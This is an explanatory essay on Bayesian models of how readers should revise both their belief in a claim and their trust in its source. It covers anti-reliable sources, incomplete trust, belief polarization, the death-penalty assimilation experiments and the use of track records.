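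A reader who began with a prior of 0.05 would raise their belief to 0.17 after the same "flaw" report, and their trust would fall to 0.13. This reader would think the source is probably random but still consider the flaw more than three times as likely as before. The report's likelihood ratio is 4 for both readers because it depends on their initial trust and the random source's habits, not on the prior. The prior does affect how much the report changes their trust in the source.

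A reader can easily count the surprise twice. They might lower their trust to 0.47 because the claim was surprising, then use that lower figure to weigh the same report. Their belief in the claim would then rise from 0.30 to 0.55 instead of 0.63. The reader who began at 0.05 would, by the same mistake, reach 0.06 instead of 0.17. The formula for belief already accounts for the chance that the source is random, so the correct input is the reader's trust before the report.

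### When a report should raise trust

A reliable source reports a flaw exactly as often as flaws occur, which the reader put at probability h before reading the report. A random source reports a flaw at rate a. The report is evidence for whichever kind of source was more likely to issue it, so the reader's trust in the source rises only if h > a.

If a random source reports "flaw" half the time, this rule matches the common intuition that expected claims raise trust in a source and surprising claims lower it. The intuition can fail when an unreliable source would favor one answer. For example, an unreliable developer might report "flaw" only 10% of the time, and an unreliable critic 90% of the time. The table gives the results for a reader with a prior of 0.30 and trust of 0.60.

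| Random source's rate of "flaw" | Belief after "flaw" | Trust after "flaw" | Belief after "no flaw" | Trust after "no flaw" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (developer) | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| 0.90 (critic) | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.91 |

The reader expected "no flaw" with a probability of 0.70, yet trusts the developer less after hearing it from them. An unreliable developer would issue that report 90% of the time, which makes it slightly more typical of an unreliable developer than of a reliable one. A "flaw" report from the same developer is surprising and raises trust to 0.82. A report against a source's own interest can therefore improve its reputation, provided that the admission is not staged.

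### Sources that can make honest mistakes

In the basic model, a reliable evaluator never errs, which is too strict when the evaluator's test is imperfect. The 2002 version adds the test result as a fourth variable between the flaw and the report, so a reliable source can still report a false positive.

Suppose the source claims to use the sound evaluator's test, which reports "flaw" for 80% of flawed systems and 10% of sound ones. The reader's trust in the source is again 0.60, and a random source reports "flaw" half the time. The probability of a "flaw" report is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.68, for a flawed system and 0.26 for a sound one, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2.6. After a "flaw" report, the reader's belief that the system is flawed rises from 0.30 to 0.53, compared with 0.77 at full trust, and trust in the source falls from 0.60 to 0.48.

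This version fits evaluation reports better because an evaluator usually passes on a result rather than simply vouching for a claim. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018) call these the transmission and testimonial aspects of reliability.

The basic model has another limit when a source reports on the same system more than once. Two "flaw" reports in a row raise the reader's belief to 0.75 and their trust to 0.64, because a source tossing coins would often contradict itself. But a stubborn critic would also keep reporting "flaw", so repetition is a poor reason to trust a source who may be one. If the source reports "flaw" once and "no flaw" once, trust drops to zero and belief returns to 0.30, because the model assumes that a trustworthy source never errs and so never contradicts itself. Real evaluators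 sometimes correct a mistake, and that is not a good reason to dismiss them.

### Models that leave trust alone

Many models of testimony use a report only to revise belief in the claim. Merdes and colleagues cite the models of Schum and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which the source's reliability is uncertain but stays fixed. Bovens and Hartmann also take this approach in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, where sources assert true claims at one rate and false claims at a lower rate.

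A fixed model can give the right answer for a single report. If the source has a 0.60 chance of being reliable and otherwise reports at random, flawed systems get a "flaw" report 80% of the time and sound systems 20% of the time. A reader who used only those two rates would also arrive at 0.63. The two methods give different answers when the same source reports on a second system. Suppose the source reports "flaw" for both systems, the flaws are unrelated, the source is either reliable about both or random about both, and the reader's prior that the second system is flawed is 0.30.

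| Prior for the first system | Trust after the first report | Belief about the second system, with joint updating | Belief about the second system, with fixed trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.63 |

The first report, of a surprising flaw, has made the source less credible on everything else. The reader should apply this lower trust to the second report, because it is new evidence about a different system. If the first flaw was real, the source doesn't deserve to lose credibility, but the reader doesn't yet know whether it was.

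Jeffrey conditionalization, a rule named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, also leaves trust alone. It covers cases in which an experience makes a reader more confident of some evidence without making them certain of it. If E is the evidence and q is its new probability:

new belief in H = (belief in H given E) × q + (belief in H given not-E) × (1 − q)

The probability of the flaw is 0.77 if the sound evaluator's test flagged the system and 0.09 if it didn't. A reader who hears a second-hand account of the result and becomes 80% confident that the test flagged the system should therefore assign the flaw a probability of 0.64.

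The rule takes the 80% as given. As Merdes and colleagues point out, it has no step for working out that figure from the source's reliability or for revising trust in the source afterwards. The source's accuracy is a different number and can't be used in its place. Suppose the source passes on test results correctly 80% of the time. The test flags 31% of systems, so after hearing "flaw" the reader should be 64% confident that the test flagged this one. With that figure, belief in the flaw comes to 0.53, which matches the result from the network with the imperfect test.

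### Sources that may be worse than random

The worst source in the Bovens and Hartmann model is uninformative. Olsson (2011), in *A Simulation Approach to Veritistic Social Epistemology*, used a different model, developed with Staffan Angere, which also includes anti-reliable sources. The reader spreads their trust over every possible accuracy x, from 1 for a source that is always right, through 0.5 for a coin toss, to 0 for one that is always wrong. Let m be the average of this distribution. As Merdes and colleagues present the model, a "flaw" report changes belief as follows:

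belief in the flaw = m × h / (m × h + (1 − m) × (1 − h))

The reader also adjusts the weight on each accuracy x:

new weight of x = old weight × (x × h + (1 − x) × (1 − h)) / (m × h + (1 − m) × (1 − h))

The second formula multiplies the weight on each kind of source by the probability that such a source would give the report. A "flaw" report shifts weight from accurate sources to inaccurate ones if h is below 0.5, and in the other direction if h is above 0.5.

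If the average is below 0.5, the reader treats the source as anti-reliable, sometimes with good reason. But the reader's prior beliefs about one system can also push the average below 0.5, and those beliefs then determine whether the source's next report counts for or against its claim.

Suppose two readers both think there is a 50% chance that an evaluator is always right, a 40% chance that it tosses a coin and a 10% chance that it is always wrong, so m, its expected accuracy, is 0.70. The evaluator then reports a flaw in system A. The first reader had given the flaw a prior probability of 0.30, and the second had given it 0.05. After the report, the first reader's m falls to 0.60 and the second reader's to 0.39.

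The evaluator then reports a flaw in an unrelated system B. Both readers had put the probability of that flaw at 0.30. The first reader's belief rises to 0.39, while the second reader's falls to 0.22. They started with the same trust in the evaluator and read the same two reports, so they update in opposite directions only because they disagreed about system A.

Merdes and colleagues call this consequence problematic, even though each reader has followed the rules of probability from their own starting point. The problem is that neither reader has checked any of the reports, so the second now treats the evaluator's claims as evidence that the opposite is true purely because the evaluator disagreed with what they already believed.

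The result depends heavily on the 10% chance that the evaluator is always wrong. That chance is high, because few sources are wrong every time, whether through lying or through a systematic mistake such as swapping the labels on a scale. If both readers put this chance at 1% and the chance of a coin toss at 49%, the second reader's m would fall only to 0.53, and the report on system B would raise their belief from 0.30 to 0.32. Readers can therefore avoid most of the problem by giving anti-reliability substantial weight only when they have specific reasons to suspect it.

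Ruling out the possibility that a source is anti-reliable also has a drawback, because the reader can then never recognize one that is. But allowing for that possibility may not be enough. In simulations by Merdes and colleagues, readers who began with mild trust and no useful prior knowledge failed to identify anti-reliable sources under either model.

### Doubting the stated process

Both models start from a list of the ways a source might behave. *Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (Noor and Yang, 2026) starts instead from a reader's choices and derives what the reader must think about the source. The reader is told how likely each report is in each possible state of the world, and then receives a report. An outside observer sees which bets the reader prefers before and after receiving the report.

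Besides the standard assumption that the reader maximizes expected utility, Noor and Yang place five conditions, or axioms, on these choices:

- If the reader would prefer one bet to another whichever of two processes had produced the report, they should still prefer it when a lottery decides between the processes.
- When two bets differ only in certain states, the comparison should depend only on how likely the report is in those states.
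- Adding the same amount to the report's probability in every state makes the report less informative, and should push the reader's preferences towards those they had before it.
- The stated process must make some difference to the reader.
- Multiplying the report's probability in every state by the same number should change nothing. Noor and Yang call this homogeneity.

The paper proves that a reader satisfies all five conditions exactly when the reader applies Bayes' rule to the stated process. Homogeneity holds for such a reader because Bayes' rule uses only the ratio of the probabilities. A report with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1 has the same effect as one with probabilities of 0.08 and 0.01.

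The main theorem concerns a reader who satisfies every condition except homogeneity. Such a reader might appear to be breaking the rules of probability. Noor and Yang prove that their beliefs are still those of a Bayesian, but of one who isn't sure that the stated process produced the report. If t is trust in the stated process, this reader uses the following probability for the report in each state:

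t × stated probability + (1 − t) × probability under an alternative process

As long as the reader treats at least one of the possible stated processes as uninformative, only one value of t fits their choices. If t is below 1, only one alternative process fits them as well. The observer can therefore infer both how distrustful the reader is and what they suspect. The proof requires at least four possible states, although Noor and Yang apply the formula to simpler cases with two.

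For example, someone who gets a text message asking for money may worry about the sender if it seems to come from a relative, but suspect a scam if it seems to come from an acquaintance. Suppose a request that really came from the acquaintance would be just as good a sign of need, but acquaintances make such requests far less often. Scams then make up a larger share of the requests that seem to come from acquaintances, so the recipient should trust those requests less.

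The same effect qualifies the earlier result that a "flaw" report keeps its ratio of 8 even when the developer hides 90% of its "flaw" results. Such a developer reports a flaw in only 8% of flawed systems and 1% of sound ones, but the calculation assumed the reader was certain that the developer reported this way. Suppose instead that the reader's trust in this account is 0.80, and that the alternative is an uninformative process that produces a "flaw" report half the time, such as a prankster posting under the developer's name.

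| Stated probability of "flaw" (flawed, sound) | Stated ratio | Ratio at trust 0.80 | Belief after the report | Trust after the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80, 0.10 | 8 | 4.1 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.08, 0.01 | 8 | 1.5 | 0.39 | 0.20 |

In the first row, the reader uses probabilities of 0.74 for a flawed system (0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.5) and 0.18 for a sound one, which gives a ratio of 4.1. In the second, they use 0.164 and 0.108, which gives a ratio of 1.5. The alternative process contributes 0.10 to each figure. That is a modest addition when the stated process often reports flaws, but it makes up most of both figures in the second row.

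The result depends on what the reader suspects. If the alternative process produced a report of "flaw" only 1% of the time, the ratio in the second row would be 6.6, and the rare report would keep most of its evidential weight. A reader who dismisses a report because it is unusual therefore needs a reason to think some other process would produce it more often.

The last column of the table comes from a formula that generalizes the one for trust in the Bovens and Hartmann model. Let S be the overall probability of the report under the stated process, averaged over the reader's prior, and let R be its probability under the alternative:

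trust after the report = t × S / (t × S + (1 − t) × R)

Trust in the source rises only if S is greater than R. In the basic Bovens and Hartmann model, S is the claim's prior probability and R is the rate at which a random source asserts it, so the rule is the same as before.

### What the alternative process can stand for

The alternative process can represent several of the faults described earlier. The clerk who enters the wrong result in one report out of twenty is equivalent to a mixture of 90% sound evaluator and 10% coin toss, which gives the same 77% and 14% as before. A critic who might be inventing results can be modeled as a mixture of the sound evaluator and a source that always says "flaw". At trust of 0.80, a "flaw" report from this critic has a ratio of 3 instead of 8, while a "no flaw" report keeps its full force because only the honest process could have produced it. Noor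 and Yang also allow the alternative to be an average of several theories, as when a reader has heard different accounts of how a news outlet slants its reports.

A reader who suspects that a source's reports may be uninformative underreacts to every report compared with someone who fully trusts the source, and underreacts more to rarer reports. On Noor and Yang's account, this can be a warranted discount, though psychologists who saw only the size of the changes might call it conservatism, a common finding in experiments on belief. The leading non-Bayesian rules Noor and Yang compare all preserve homogeneity, meaning that a report's rarity doesn't affect the update if its likelihood ratio stays the same. Varying rarity while holding that ratio constant could therefore help distinguish distrust from faulty reasoning, in a person or a language model.

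The theorem assumes that trust and the suspected alternative stay the same when the stated process changes, which will often be unrealistic. An evaluator that claims its test catches 99.9% of flaws and never raises a false alarm may deserve less trust because of that claim. Noor and Yang acknowledge that a sender's description of its process can be evidence about the sender, and they restrict their result to sets of processes for which it isn't.

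### Whether people revise trust in this way

Collins and colleagues used short invented scenarios to test whether people revise their belief in a claim and their trust in its source together. In one, a man called Michael recommended a remedy for a severe cough. Some participants read that he was a clinical nurse specialist, and others that he was a drug addict. The remedy was either plenty of fluids, which people would expect, or valium, which they wouldn't.

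In two of the experiments, participants rated how convincing a claim was from 0 to 10, then learned who had made it and rated it again. In two others, participants rated the source's reliability before and after reading the claim. In each pair, one experiment used volunteers recruited mostly through Lund University, and the other used workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The table gives the average changes, with 95% credible intervals in brackets.

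| What changed | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim, after a reliable source made it | +1.84 (1.37 to 2.30) | +2.23 (1.76 to 2.70) |
| Claim, after an unreliable source made it | −0.72 (−1.15 to −0.29) | −1.73 (−2.28 to −1.18) |
| Source, after an expected claim | +0.45 (0.18 to 0.74) | +0.51 (0.20 to 0.83) |
| Source, after an unexpected claim | −1.12 (−1.43 to −0.80) | −0.20 (−0.64 to 0.22) |

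The experiments on claims had 99 and 79 participants, and those on sources had 131 and 79. Expected claims raised the ratings of sources in both versions. Unexpected claims clearly lowered them in the first version, but the result in the second was inconclusive. One possible reason is that the "unexpected" claims were less surprising to the second group. In the experiments on claims, the average initial rating of these claims was 2.96 out of 10 in the first version and 4.31 in the second. If the ratings roughly track probabilities, 4.31 is close to the midpoint, where a model that assumes an unreliable source answers by tossing a coin predicts no change in trust.

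Collins and colleagues take the falls in the second row as evidence that people treat some sources as anti-reliable, which fits Olsson's model better than the basic Bovens and Hartmann model. But participants rated how convincing a claim was, not how probable it was. Someone might find "take valium" less convincing from a drug addict without thinking it less likely to be true. Participants also gave their first rating before they knew of any source, so they may have trusted the claim as they would any printed statement, then withdrawn that trust when they learned who had made it.

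A final experiment tested 416 participants' impressions of a source without asking about its reliability. Some participants read that a source had made an expected or an unexpected claim, then rated a neutral claim from the same source on another subject, such as whether a new medicine could prevent heart attacks. A third group saw only the neutral claim. Participants who had first read an expected claim rated the neutral one 0.64 points higher than those who had first read an unexpected one (0.24 to 1.05). They had carried an impression of the source from one subject to the next, although nobody had told them whether the first claim was true. The comparisons with the third group were inconclusive by the researchers' criterion, so the experiment doesn't establish how much of the gap came from gaining trust and how much from losing it.

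These experiments tested only the direction in which people revised their beliefs. To test the size of the revisions, researchers would need participants' probabilities for the claim, for the source's reliability and for what an unreliable source would say. Noor and Yang cite a more quantitative experiment by Hu, in which 95% of subjects behaved as though they did not fully trust the process they were told had produced their information.

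## When discounting a contrary result is an error

A reader who thinks a flaw very unlikely should trust a source less after it reports one. The reader who began with a 0.05 probability of a flaw was correct to cut their trust in the source from 0.60 to 0.13 after a single "flaw" report. But someone who wants to keep a belief can blame the source whenever a report contradicts them, and this looks the same. Philosophers, psychologists and economists disagree about how much of people's actual discounting is justified.

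When the calculation is done correctly, a few contrary reports can soon overturn a belief. If three unrelated evaluators, each trusted at 0.60, all report "flaw", the reader's probability that there is a flaw rises from 0.05 to 0.17, then 0.46, then 0.77. For a reader who counts the surprise twice, by lowering their trust before weighing each report, it rises only to 0.06, 0.09 and 0.13. Both readers could truthfully say that they distrust sources who make surprising claims, so their stated reasons would not show which of them had made the error.

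### Dismissing a contrary result and examining it

In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Kelly distinguishes two ways of resisting contrary evidence. He names the first after Saul Kripke, who posed a puzzle about it. A Kripkean dogmatist believes that a system is safe, infers that any evidence to the contrary must be misleading, and ignores it. Kelly thinks everyone would agree that this is unreasonable, but explaining why takes some work because the inference looks valid. He credits Gilbert Harman with the explanation that the dogmatist may have had good grounds for the belief before the contrary report arrived, but the report changes their total evidence, which may no longer support the belief they used to dismiss it.

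Dogmatism also makes the order of the evidence matter. If two equally reliable authorities disagree, the dogmatist sides with whichever they consulted first, even if they chose the order by tossing a coin. Kelly assumes that the order in which evidence arrives should not affect what it is reasonable to believe, a principle he calls the commutativity of evidence.

People in experiments mostly resist contrary evidence in another way, which Kelly describes as giving it greater scrutiny. He illustrates the difference with Cebes, who hears Socrates argue that humans have immortal souls and doesn't believe it. In one version, Cebes rejects the argument on the grounds that its conclusion is false. In the other, his disbelief leads him to study the argument closely, and he finds an equivocation. His disbelief explains why he looked, but he rejects the argument because of the equivocation, which would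 be an equally good reason for someone who accepted the conclusion.

The same holds for explanations. If a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than its neighbor, someone who doubts that the penalty deters crime will look harder for another cause, and may find a plausible one. They should then give the figures less weight than someone who never thought of that cause. Kelly treats how much effort to spend examining evidence as a practical matter, which can depend on whether one has a flight to catch, but how confident to be afterwards depends on the evidence. According to *Virtuous and Vicious Selective Scrutiny* (2021), this view commits him to the claim that selective scrutiny is a rational practice.

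Whether discounting a contrary result is an error depends on what the reader does with the reports they didn't examine. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 0.60 chance that a source ran the sound evaluator's test properly and a 0.40 chance that it botched the test and the result was a coin toss. The reader audits every "flaw" report, and an audit always reveals which of the two happened. If the test was botched, the reader's probability that there is a flaw stays at 0.30. If it was run properly, the probability rises to 0.77. The reader doesn't audit "no flaw" reports. Since some of those are coin tosses, a "no flaw" report should lower the probability only to 0.16, not to the 0.09 that would be right if the test were known to have been run properly.

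With those figures, the reader's expected later belief is 0.30, so auditing only one side introduces no bias. But a reader who takes the unaudited "no flaw" reports at face value, and drops to 0.09, will end up at 0.26 on average. Selective auditing is coherent only if the reader gives less weight to the welcome reports they didn't audit and full weight to the unwelcome ones that passed.

### When the same evidence should drive readers apart

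Psychologists often took it as a sign of irrationality when two people read the same evidence and each became surer of their own side. *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014) shows that it is such a sign only if the two agree about what the evidence means. In the paper's example, two spectators glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. The one who thinks Smith is playing white concludes that Smith is the stronger player, while the one who thinks Smith is playing black concludes that Jones is.

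If two readers agree on how likely a report would be if there were a flaw and how likely it would be if there were none, they must update their beliefs in the same direction, however far apart they started. They can update in opposite directions only if they disagree about something else that affects the report, such as the quality of the test or the wishes of the evaluator.

Jern and colleagues built a model of this kind for an experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read one study finding that it deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. In the model, Alice gives deterrence a probability of 0.80 but gives only a 0.20 probability that most experts share her view. Bob gives deterrence 0.20 and gives a 0.80 probability that most experts believe in it. If the experts are right, a study gets the right answer 90% of the time. If they are wrong, their bias works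 against the truth, so the two results are equally likely.

A pair of conflicting studies is then more probable if the experts are wrong (0.25) than if they are right (0.09). Alice thinks the experts disagree with her, so evidence that they are wrong is evidence for her own view. In the model, her belief in deterrence rises from 0.80 to 0.88, and Bob's falls from 0.20 to 0.12.

Jern and colleagues also drew probabilities at random for three networks that allow this result. Between 4.8% and 11.7% of the draws made the two readers diverge, so divergence doesn't require carefully chosen probabilities, but it isn't the usual outcome. Jern and colleagues suggest a similar account of an experiment in which supporters and opponents of nuclear power read about the same breakdown, which operators had safely contained. Someone who thinks breakdowns are inevitable concludes that the safeguards work,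 while someone who thinks a safe plant would have no breakdowns concludes that this plant isn't safe.

Jern and colleagues do not claim that participants reasoned in these ways, only that the data can't rule it out. So a model that fits someone's update doesn't show that the update was justified. Alice's update is coherent if she already thought that experts disagreed with her and were prone to bias. If she adopted those opinions because a study went against her, they are only an excuse for discounting it, even if the numbers in the model are the same.

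### Distrust that reinforces existing beliefs

Readers' beliefs can also diverge when they share the same suspicion of a source. According to Noor and Yang, Gentzkow and Shapiro (2006) modeled people who don't know whether a news source is of high or low quality. How much they trust the source after a report depends on what they believed before it, which produces a form of confirmation bias even though everyone uses Bayes' rule. The basic Bovens and Hartmann model produces the same effect.

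Noor and Yang worked out when limited trust has this effect. They call updating confirmatory if anyone sufficiently confident of either answer becomes more confident on average. This happens exactly when the source's stated process is more accurate, for both flawed and sound systems, than the alternative the reader suspects. The result assumes that the reader doesn't fully trust the source and never updates in the opposite direction to the one the stated process would justify.

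The sound evaluator meets this condition if the reader suspects it of tossing a coin, a method that would be right about only half the systems of each kind. The table shows readers with a trust of 0.60 in an evaluator that is in fact sound. Each reader's prior matches the true share of flawed systems among those they are judging.

| Prior belief in the flaw | Chance of "flaw" the reader expects | Actual chance of "flaw" | Average belief after the report |
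|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 28.1% | 13.5% | 0.036 |
| 0.30 | 38.6% | 31.0% | 0.272 |
| 0.90 | 63.8% | 73.0% | 0.915 |

The reader who begins at 0.30 satisfies the martingale property. They expect a "flaw" report 38.6% of the time, and if that were the true rate, their later beliefs would average exactly 0.30. But the evaluator reports "flaw" only 31% of the time, so the reader lowers their belief more often than they expected to. An observer who knows that the evaluator is sound can predict this drift, but the reader can't. A predictable drift towards what someone already believes is called entrenchment. If a reader's beliefs drift this way, the reader is wrong about the source or reasoning badly, but the drift alone doesn't show which.

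In this model, the level of trust affects the size of the drift, but its direction depends only on how the stated process compares with the suspected one. If the suspected process is more accurate on both kinds of system, the drift reverses and pulls strong beliefs towards the middle. Even with the drift in the table, many separate tests by the sound evaluator would still bring a reader with fixed trust of 0.60 to the truth, only more slowly.

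If the stated test is equally accurate for flawed and sound systems, two conflicting reports, one "flaw" and one "no flaw", can push two readers of this kind apart only if the readers suspect different biases. Suppose the test is right 80% of the time in both directions, and both readers trust an evaluator with probability 0.60. The first reader starts with a 0.70 probability that the system is flawed and suspects that bad evaluators whitewash, reporting "flaw" only 10% of the time whatever the facts. The second starts at 0.30 and suspects that bad evaluators are alarmists who report "flaw" 90% of the time. After both reports, the first reader is at 0.81 and the second at 0.19.

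One person believes in the flaw and suspects evaluators of whitewashing, while the other doubts it and suspects them of alarmism. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, but whether they are being reasonable depends on why they hold these suspicions. The suspicions may be sound if each person has seen evaluators behave that way before. They have no such support if each person holds them only to keep an existing belief about the flaw.

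### The death-penalty experiment

The experiment that Jern and colleagues modeled is the best-known evidence that people treat contrary results unfairly. In *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) argued that people with strong opinions accept confirming evidence at face value and examine disconfirming evidence critically. They surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with strong, consistent views on the death penalty, half for it and half against (Guess and Coppock 2020 give the full design and results).

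Each student read about two invented studies with opposite conclusions. One tracked murder rates over time and the other compared different states, and the researchers varied which method went with which conclusion. For each study, students first saw only the result and rated how it had changed their views. They then read about the methods, along with criticisms, and rated the study's quality and, again, how their views had changed. All ratings ran from −8 to 8, and a positive change meant a move towards belief in deterrence.

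| | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the study that found deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 |
| Quality of the study that found none | −1.6 | −0.3 |
| Change after the result "deters" | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Change after the result "doesn't deter" | −0.9 | −1.6 |
| Change after details of the "deters" study | 0.7 | −1.0 |
| Change after details of the "doesn't deter" study | 0.7 | −0.8 |

When they knew only the results, both groups of students moved in the direction of the evidence, but each moved less for the result it disliked, as a reader who discounts surprising reports would. Their views moved apart only after they read the details and criticisms, when each group reported that even the opposing study had strengthened its own view. Discounting can't explain that, because ignoring the study completely would have left their views unchanged. The students must have learned something from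 the criticisms, taken the opposing researchers' findings as evidence for the opposite conclusion, or misjudged how their own views had changed.

Some evidence supports the last explanation. Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure with 118 people online and got the same pattern, with larger changes. But they point out that participants reported their own changes of mind, and that no replication that measured opinions before and after has found the two sides moving apart. The original experiment also had no control group, because everyone read the same mixture of evidence. When Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to different amounts of evidence for and against deterrence, supporters and opponents both moved towards the evidence they had read.

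Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, also concluded that mixed evidence only occasionally makes moderate views more extreme. They distinguish this from a shift from neutral to moderate, which earlier work had also counted as polarization. The more robust finding is that people rate studies lower when they disagree with them. Guess and Coppock note that someone can rate a study poorly and still learn from it, so a low rating alone doesn't show that a reader refused to update.

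### Scientists who judge a study by its result

Scientists do this too. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, ran an experiment with advanced graduate students in the sciences and an experimental survey of practicing scientists on opposite sides of a controversy. Both the students and the practicing scientists rated research reports higher in quality when the reports agreed with their existing beliefs. Among the students, the effect was larger for those with stronger beliefs.

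Joint updating predicts both findings. Suppose two scientists begin with trust of 0.60 in a study that reports an effect, and a bad study would report an effect half the time. If their priors for the effect are 0.70 and 0.30, their trust should become 0.68 and 0.47. If their priors are 0.95 and 0.05, it should become 0.74 and 0.13. The agreement effect that Koehler found therefore doesn't by itself prove that the scientists made a mistake.

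The defense is weaker when readers can see the methods. Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, sent 75 journal reviewers manuscripts that described identical experimental procedures but reported positive, negative, mixed or no results. The reviewers were strongly biased against results that contradicted their own theoretical views, and they also agreed poorly with one another. An unwelcome result might be a reason to suspect that the experimenters hadn't followed the procedure or had made up the data, but it can't make the described procedure any worse. A reviewer who marks down a design they would have accepted with the opposite result is treating doubt about the result as a flaw in the method.

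### Several reports from one source

Even an unbiased reader can entrench a belief by revising trust after each report and then forgetting where the new figure came from. Suppose a source with trust of 0.60 reports "flaw" twice about the same system, and a random source would report "flaw" half the time. The correct belief after both reports is 0.75. A reader who updates after the first report has a belief of 0.63 and trust of 0.47. If they reuse those figures in the formulas for the second report, as if belief and trust were still independent, they get a belief of 0.83.

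The mistake is easiest to see in the hundred cases used earlier. After the first "flaw" report, 38 cases remain. The source is reliable and the system flawed in 18, the source is random and the system flawed in 6, and the source is random and the system sound in 14. None of them combines a reliable source with a sound system, because a reliable source would not have reported a flaw in a sound system. A reader who multiplies the separate figures for belief and trust gives that impossible combination a probability of 0.17. The second "flaw" report rules it out again, and the reader counts this as new evidence.

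The correct method keeps all 38 cases until the second report is applied. That report is consistent with the 18 cases with a reliable source and half of the 20 with a random one. Of the 28 cases that remain, 21 have flawed systems, or 0.75.

The shortcut also makes the order of reports matter, which violates Kelly's principle. Suppose the source gives three "flaw" reports and three "no flaw" reports about one system. In the basic model, a source that contradicts itself must be random, so the reader should return to 0.30 whatever the order. With the shortcut, the reader ends up at 0.65 if the "flaw" reports came first and at 0.04 if the "no flaw" reports came first. This happens because the reader forms a belief from the early reports and then discounts the source for contradicting it.

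A reader can avoid this by keeping a list of everything the source has reported and, each time a new report arrives, recalculating from their original belief and their original trust in the source. Few people do that, and it may be unrealistic to expect it. A rougher safeguard is to check whether the same reports in reverse order would have led to the same conclusion.

### Simulated readers who revise their trust

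Revising trust one report at a time might still be useful if it made readers more accurate. Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow tested this in simulations published in 2018, using Olsson's model. Each simulated reader began with average trust of about two thirds and received ten reports about one claim from a single source. Some readers revised their trust after every report, according to how well the report agreed with their current belief, while others kept their trust fixed. The researchers varied the source's true accuracy from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and ran each combination 1,000 times.

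Readers who revised their trust in the source were about as accurate as those who did not. Von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn (2019) call such results "disastrous" in *The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust*, and add that the readers who revised their trust did slightly worse when the source was reliable. In later simulations by the same researchers, readers who followed the Bovens and Hartmann model one report at a time did no better.

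A short calculation shows why neither strategy coped with an anti-reliable source. A reader starts with a belief of 0.50 that a system is flawed and is unsure how much to trust the source, with trust averaging two thirds. The system is sound, but the source reports "flaw" three times. The first report raises the reader's belief to 0.67. The second agrees with that belief, so it also raises the reader's trust, even though the belief came from the source's first report. After the third, the reader's belief in the flaw is 0.90 and their average trust is 0.75. A reader with fixed trust would be at 0.89.

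Independent knowledge helps somewhat. Simulated readers who revised their trust in the source estimated its accuracy better when the researchers told them how often claims of that type were true, especially if nearly all or nearly none were. But in those extreme cases, they relied so heavily on this knowledge that they practically ignored the reports.

von Sydow and colleagues then linked 50 simulated readers in a network in which they could pass on their opinions. The claim was always true. With a source that was right 66% of the time, readers who revised their trust got closer to the truth at first, but those with fixed trust later overtook them. In some runs, the readers who revised their trust split into lasting camps with opposite beliefs. Each camp could come to regard messages from the other as anti-reliable, and so as support for its own view. None of these readers had any wish to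 be right or any stake in the claim, so a lasting split between people is not in itself proof of motivated reasoning.

### Signs of an unwarranted discount

An outsider can rarely see the probabilities that would justify a reader in discounting a result, but some patterns of discounting are hard to reconcile with any stable view of the source.

A reader may choose how much to discount a report after seeing its result. Suppose they think an unreliable source would report "flaw" half the time, but on receiving a "flaw" report they raise that figure to 90%. With a prior of 0.30 and trust of 0.60, their belief in the flaw rises to 0.53 instead of 0.63. If they would have kept the original figure after a "no flaw" report, their expected later belief is 0.26. This is below their prior, so before seeing any report they can expect, on average, to become less worried about the flaw. A surprising result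 can properly lower trust in a source, but it doesn't by itself show how unreliable sources behave, and a reader who had a view about that could have written it down before looking.

One-sided discounts need more care, because a source's known bias justifies discounting results in that direction. The warning sign is that the reader discounts results they disagree with rather than results the source is biased toward. For example, a reader might find fault with the methods of a report that found a flaw, but accept a report that used the same methods and found none.

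Readers can check the size of a discount against the reason given for it. If a reader says that a critic turns half of its clean results into "flaw" reports, a "flaw" report from that critic should raise their probability of a flaw from 0.30 to 0.41. If they raise it only to 0.32, they are treating the critic as though it does this to 88% of its clean results. If they believe the higher figure, they should state and defend it.

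A discount is hardest to defend when it would apply to any report of a flaw, whoever wrote it. A reader might attribute a "flaw" report to hostility if it comes from a critic, to publicity-seeking if it comes from the developer, and to inexperience if it comes from a public institute. Each explanation is sometimes true. But a reader who always finds one is treating every "flaw" report as uninformative, and so can't take any reassurance from the same evaluators' "no flaw" reports either. A simple way to check for this is to ask the reader beforehand which report, and from whom, would raise their belief in the flaw, and by how much.

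## Track records, open methods and several evaluators

Readers who judge a source by whether it agrees with them can't tell whether a source they disagree with is unreliable. They need evidence about the source that doesn't depend on what they already believe about the claim. They can check the source's earlier reports against what turned out to be true, inspect the data and method behind the new report, or compare it with reports from other evaluators.

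### Learning from past reports

Suppose a reader finds out the truth about ten systems that an evaluator once reported on, and six of the reports were correct. Ten reports are too few to fix the evaluator's accuracy at 60%, so the reader should combine them with what they thought beforehand. The usual tool is the beta distribution, which spreads belief over every possible accuracy from 0 to 1. Its two parameters work like counts of correct and incorrect reports. A reader with mild initial trust might start from beta(2, 1), which has a mean of 2/3, and add the new counts:

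beta(2 + 6, 1 + 4) = beta(8, 5), with a mean of 8/13 = 0.62

The standard deviation is 0.13, so the evaluator could easily be right half the time or three-quarters of the time. With 60 correct reports out of 100, the mean would be 0.60 and the standard deviation only 0.05.

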